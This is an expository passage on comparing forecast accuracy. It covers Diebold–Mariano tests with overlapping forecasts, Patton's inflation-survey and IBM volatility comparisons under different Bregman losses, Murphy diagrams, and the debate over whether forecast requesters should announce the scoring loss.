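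The covariances matter when forecasts overlap. A year-ahead forecast made each quarter covers three of the same quarters as the next one, so their errors are correlated. If the loss differences have correlations of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 at the first three lags, the variance of their average is four times what it would be if they were independent. A test statistic of 2.4 calculated as if they were independent should therefore be 1.2.

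Comparing fitted models also requires deciding whether to count estimation error. Kenneth West's (1996) version of the test compares the accuracy the models would have at their limiting coefficients, and corrects for the fact that the forecaster only has estimates. Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, instead keep the estimation error in the comparison and allow the models to be wrong. In Patton's example, the five-lag model always forecasts better when the coefficients are known, but a two-lag model can forecast better when they have to be estimated from 36 monthly observations. Someone choosing a method to use next month usually wants the comparison that includes estimation error.

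### Inflation surveys

Patton applied these ideas to forecasts of US consumer price inflation over the next year, made between the third quarter of 1982 and the second quarter of 2016. He used the median response in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, the Michigan Survey of Consumers (a survey of households), and the Federal Reserve staff's "Greenbook" forecasts. The two surveys cover all 136 quarters, but the Greenbook series stops at the end of 2013 because the Federal Reserve publishes those forecasts only after five years. He also compared three individual respondents to the professional survey, who are identified only by number. The table shows where the ranking changes, for $k$ from 1.1 to 4 and $a$ from −1 to 1.

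| Comparison | Better at low $k$ and $a$ | Better at high $k$ and $a$ | Switch at about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals and consumers | Professionals | Consumers | $k=3.5$, $a=0.5$ |
| Professionals and Greenbook | Professionals | Greenbook | $k=1.5$, $a=-0.2$ |
| Nos. 20 and 506 | No. 20 | No. 506 | $k=2.25$, $a=0$ |
| Nos. 506 and 510 | No. 510 | No. 510 | None |

Low values of $k$ and $a$ penalize low forecasts more heavily and high values penalize high ones, which fits the records of the two individuals who swap places. Individual 20 forecast 3.4% on average and once forecast 12.1%, while individual 506 averaged 1.6%. Actual inflation averaged 2.8% over the whole period and never exceeded 6.3%. The two did not take part in every quarter, so the averages are only a rough guide.

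The professionals and the consumers had almost the same average forecast, 3.16%, but the professionals' forecasts varied nearly twice as much and reached 8.1%. Losses that put most of the weight on high forecasts penalize the professionals heavily for forecasting too high.

Under squared error, the Greenbook comes first, the professionals second and the consumers third. But the professionals' lead over the consumers is slight, and the Diebold–Mariano tests do not reject equal accuracy for any loss. With only 136 overlapping forecasts, the data cannot show that either ranking would last. (With inflation in decimals instead of percent, the switch at $a=0.5$ would come at $a=50$.)

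### IBM's volatility

Volatility comparisons have many more observations. In his volatility paper, Patton compared two simple forecasts of the daily variance of IBM's share price, over 2,500 days from January 1994 to December 2003. One is the average of the last 60 squared returns. The other is the RiskMetrics forecast, which is the recursion for the variance with no constant,

$$f_t = 0.94 f_{t-1} + 0.06\, r_{t-1}^2.$$

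The table gives Diebold–Mariano statistics for five losses from the power family and four variance proxies. Positive values favour RiskMetrics and negative values favour the 60-day average.

| Loss | Squared return | 65-minute returns | 15-minute returns | 5-minute returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k=3$ | −1.58 | −1.66 | −1.30 | −1.35 |
| $k=2$ (squared error) | −0.59 | −0.80 | −0.03 | −0.13 |
| $k=1$ (Poisson) | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.65 | −1.55 |
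| $k=0$ (QLIKE) | 1.94 | 2.21 | 2.73 | 2.41 |
| $k=-3$ | −0.17 | 0.25 | 1.63 | 0.65 |

The minus sign on the last Poisson value is probably a misprint, since the other three values in the row are positive. The 60-day average has the lower squared error under every proxy, but none of the differences is significant. RiskMetrics has the lower QLIKE loss under every proxy, and the difference is significant at the 5% level with all three intraday proxies and narrowly misses that level with squared returns.

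The forecasts' reactions to large returns may explain the pattern. If the forecast variance is 4 and the price moves by 10%, the RiskMetrics forecast rises by 5.8 and the 60-day average by only about 1.6. When a calm day follows, squared error penalises the larger jump heavily. QLIKE penalises forecasts that are too high less, and gives more weight to quiet periods, when RiskMetrics adapts faster because it gradually reduces the weight on old turbulence. Patton also tested each forecast separately and found that neither was optimal, so the theorem about agreement does not apply.

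Only three of the table's twenty tests are significant at the 5% level, and all three use QLIKE. Someone who chose QLIKE beforehand, for example because it usually has more power for comparing variance forecasts, can reasonably conclude that RiskMetrics was better for IBM. The evidence is weaker for someone who tried all five losses and picked the one with the largest statistic.

### Checking all the losses at once

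Trying more values of $k$ or $a$ never covers the whole family, but Ehm and colleagues found a way to do so with a single curve for each forecast. It starts from an integral that appeared earlier with the mean in place of the outcome:

$$L(y,f) = \int_f^y (y-\tau)\,\varphi''(\tau)\,d\tau.$$

When the forecast is above the outcome, the limits are in reverse order and $y-\tau$ is negative, so the integral is still positive. One can therefore write every Bregman loss as

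$$L(y,f)=\int S_\tau(y,f)\,\varphi''(\tau)\,d\tau,$$

where the elementary score $S_\tau(y,f)$ is the distance $|y-\tau|$ if the threshold $\tau$ lies between forecast and outcome, and zero otherwise.

The elementary scores do not depend on the generator $\varphi$, which only determines the weight on each threshold. This curvature weight is constant for squared error, $1/\tau^2$ for QLIKE and $2e^{a\tau}$ for the exponential losses. If forecast A's average elementary score is no higher than B's at every threshold, then A's average loss is no higher under every Bregman loss. The converse also holds, because a Bregman loss can concentrate nearly all of its weight around a single threshold. When these conditions hold, Ehm and colleagues say that A dominates B.

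Suppose an investment costs $\tau$ and will return $y$, and an investor buys it only if the forecast of $y$ is above $\tau$. The elementary score is how much less the investor makes than someone who knew $y$ in advance. If the cost is 3, the forecast is 2 and the return is 6, the investor stays out and misses a gain of 3. If the forecast is 5 and the return is 1, the investor buys and loses 2. A forecast that dominates another is at least as good for such investors, whatever the investment costs.

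A Murphy diagram plots each forecast's average elementary score against the threshold. Ehm and colleagues named it after Allan Murphy, a meteorologist who described similar displays for weather forecasts in 1977. In a small example with two periods, the outcomes are 1 and then 6. Forecaster A predicts 2 and then 5, and forecaster B predicts 1 and then 4. The table gives their average elementary scores.

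| Threshold | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| just below 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 |
| just below 5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Forecaster B is better for thresholds between 1 and 2, where A's first forecast is on the wrong side of the threshold. Forecaster A is better between 4 and 5, where B's second forecast is on the wrong side. Between 5 and 6 both are wrong by the same amount, and everywhere else both scores are zero. Neither forecaster dominates, so some Bregman losses favour A and others favour B.

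Squared error weights all thresholds equally, and A has the lower average loss, 1 against 2. QLIKE gives low thresholds much more weight, and B has the lower average loss, 0.047 against 0.105. In the power family, the ranking switches at about $k=0.9$. If A had forecast 1 in the first period, it would have dominated B.

Ehm and colleagues show that it is enough to compare the curves at each forecast and just below it. On any one observation, the difference between the two scores is zero unless the threshold lies between the two forecasts, where it changes linearly with the threshold. The average difference can therefore jump or change slope only at one of the forecasts. With 136 quarters, there are at most 272 thresholds to check, each evaluated twice.

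The diagram also helps predict how a ranking changes with the loss. Raising $k$ or $a$ moves weight towards higher thresholds. If the two curves cross once, the ranking can switch at most once within each family. If they cross several times, a ranking that holds at $k=0$ and $k=2$ may still reverse at some $k$ in between.

Ehm and colleagues repeated Patton's comparison of professionals and consumers with 129 quarters of data, ending in the third quarter of 2014. The professionals were better at low thresholds and the consumers at high ones. Ehm and colleagues suggest that this is because the consumers' forecasts came closer to the high inflation rates that occurred up to 1992. The confidence bands they computed from a Diebold–Mariano test at each threshold included zero everywhere. The diagram and the tests of individual losses lead to the same conclusion, that the ranking depends on the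 loss and the sample is too small to confirm either order.

A clearer case is the probability that the American economy is shrinking in the current quarter. The outcome is 1 or 0, so the probability is its mean. Over 186 quarters, the professionals had a lower average score at every threshold than a statistical model based on the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates, but the bands for the difference excluded zero only at low thresholds. The professionals had seen some of the quarter's data and the model had not, so this is close to the case of nested information.

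Dominance is uncommon outside such cases, and *Elicitability and Identifiability of Systemic Risk Measures* (2019) calls it a "rare situation". Ehm and colleagues examined an artificial data set in which ten forecasters give probabilities for 21 events. One forecaster dominated the other in only three of the 45 pairs.

Each confidence band holds for a single threshold, so among hundreds of thresholds, some will show a significant difference by chance, even if the forecasts are equally good. Barendse and Patton (2021), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy in the Presence of a Loss Function Shape Parameter*, developed tests that cover all values of a parameter such as $k$ jointly, and also compared forecasts with Murphy diagrams. In their simulations, existing methods became unreliable as the number of values grew, while the new tests worked well in samples of realistic size.

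A Murphy diagram does not replace the declared loss when someone has to pick a winner. *Murphy Diagrams* (2017), which extends the method to measures of financial risk, explains that the diagram removes the need to choose a loss in advance, a choice that is usually hard to justify, but may show that neither forecast dominates.

### Naming the target or naming the loss

Gneiting accepts either telling forecasters the loss or naming the target they should forecast. He also supports using several measures of accuracy, as long as all of them are consistent for the target. Patton argues that the person requesting forecasts should announce the single loss that will decide the ranking, rather than only name the target, because infinitely many Bregman losses are consistent for the mean.

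Gneiting and Patton have different forecasters in mind. Gneiting's forecaster has a probability distribution for the outcome and computes the requested number from it. This person reports the same mean whichever Bregman loss will be used, so doesn't need to know the loss. Patton's forecaster has a model that cannot reproduce the conditional mean, or one with coefficients estimated from a short sample. If the model is wrong, the best coefficients depend on the loss, so an instruction to report the mean is incomplete unless it also names the loss.

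The case where forecasters have different information lies between the other two. The local and crisis forecasters already report the correct mean given what they know, so telling them the loss would not change their forecasts, but the loss would still determine which of them wins. Disclosing it in advance makes the contest fair and stops the organiser from choosing the loss afterwards.

Patton notes that under his three conditions, a second Bregman loss cannot change the ranking. When the conditions fail, averaging results over several losses can hide that one forecaster is best under the loss that matters to the user. Gneiting's advice for competitions suggests a remedy. When the losses have different targets, Gneiting would let entrants submit a separate forecast for each. By Patton's reasoning, entrants with imperfect models should also be allowed to do this when the organisers use two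 Bregman losses.

Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues call Patton's argument "a very valid point" and agree that anyone who pays forecasters by results should disclose the loss. They mention the competition platform Kaggle, which tells entrants in advance how it will score them. But they recommend Murphy diagrams when nobody can specify a single loss. This can happen when a national weather centre serves many users with different costs, when users do not know their costs or keep them secret, or when a researcher is developing a method for general use.

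The right instruction to survey respondents depends on how the organisers will use the answers. If they only want to know what people believe, naming the target is enough, though the Livingston survey does not name one. The Michigan survey asks households by what percentage they expect prices to change. A formula for the loss would be of little use to them, since few have a model to adjust.

If the organisers publish a ranking or pay the most accurate respondents, they should also name the loss. For example, they could ask professional forecasters for the mean of a particular price index's growth over the next four quarters, and state that squared error in percentage points will decide the ranking. They should also specify which release of the index will count as the outcome, because statistical agencies revise their figures. QLIKE is unsuitable here because inflation can be negative.

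Patton's argument leaves open which Bregman loss to announce. If the organisers know the consequences of forecast errors, the loss should reflect them, and a good place to start is whether forecasts that are too high are worse than forecasts that are too low. Otherwise, the choice rests on statistical considerations, such as the power of the test or the number of finite moments it needs. In the 2017 version of his paper, Patton expected the best choice to vary with the data and the forecasting problem, and left a general recommendation to further research.
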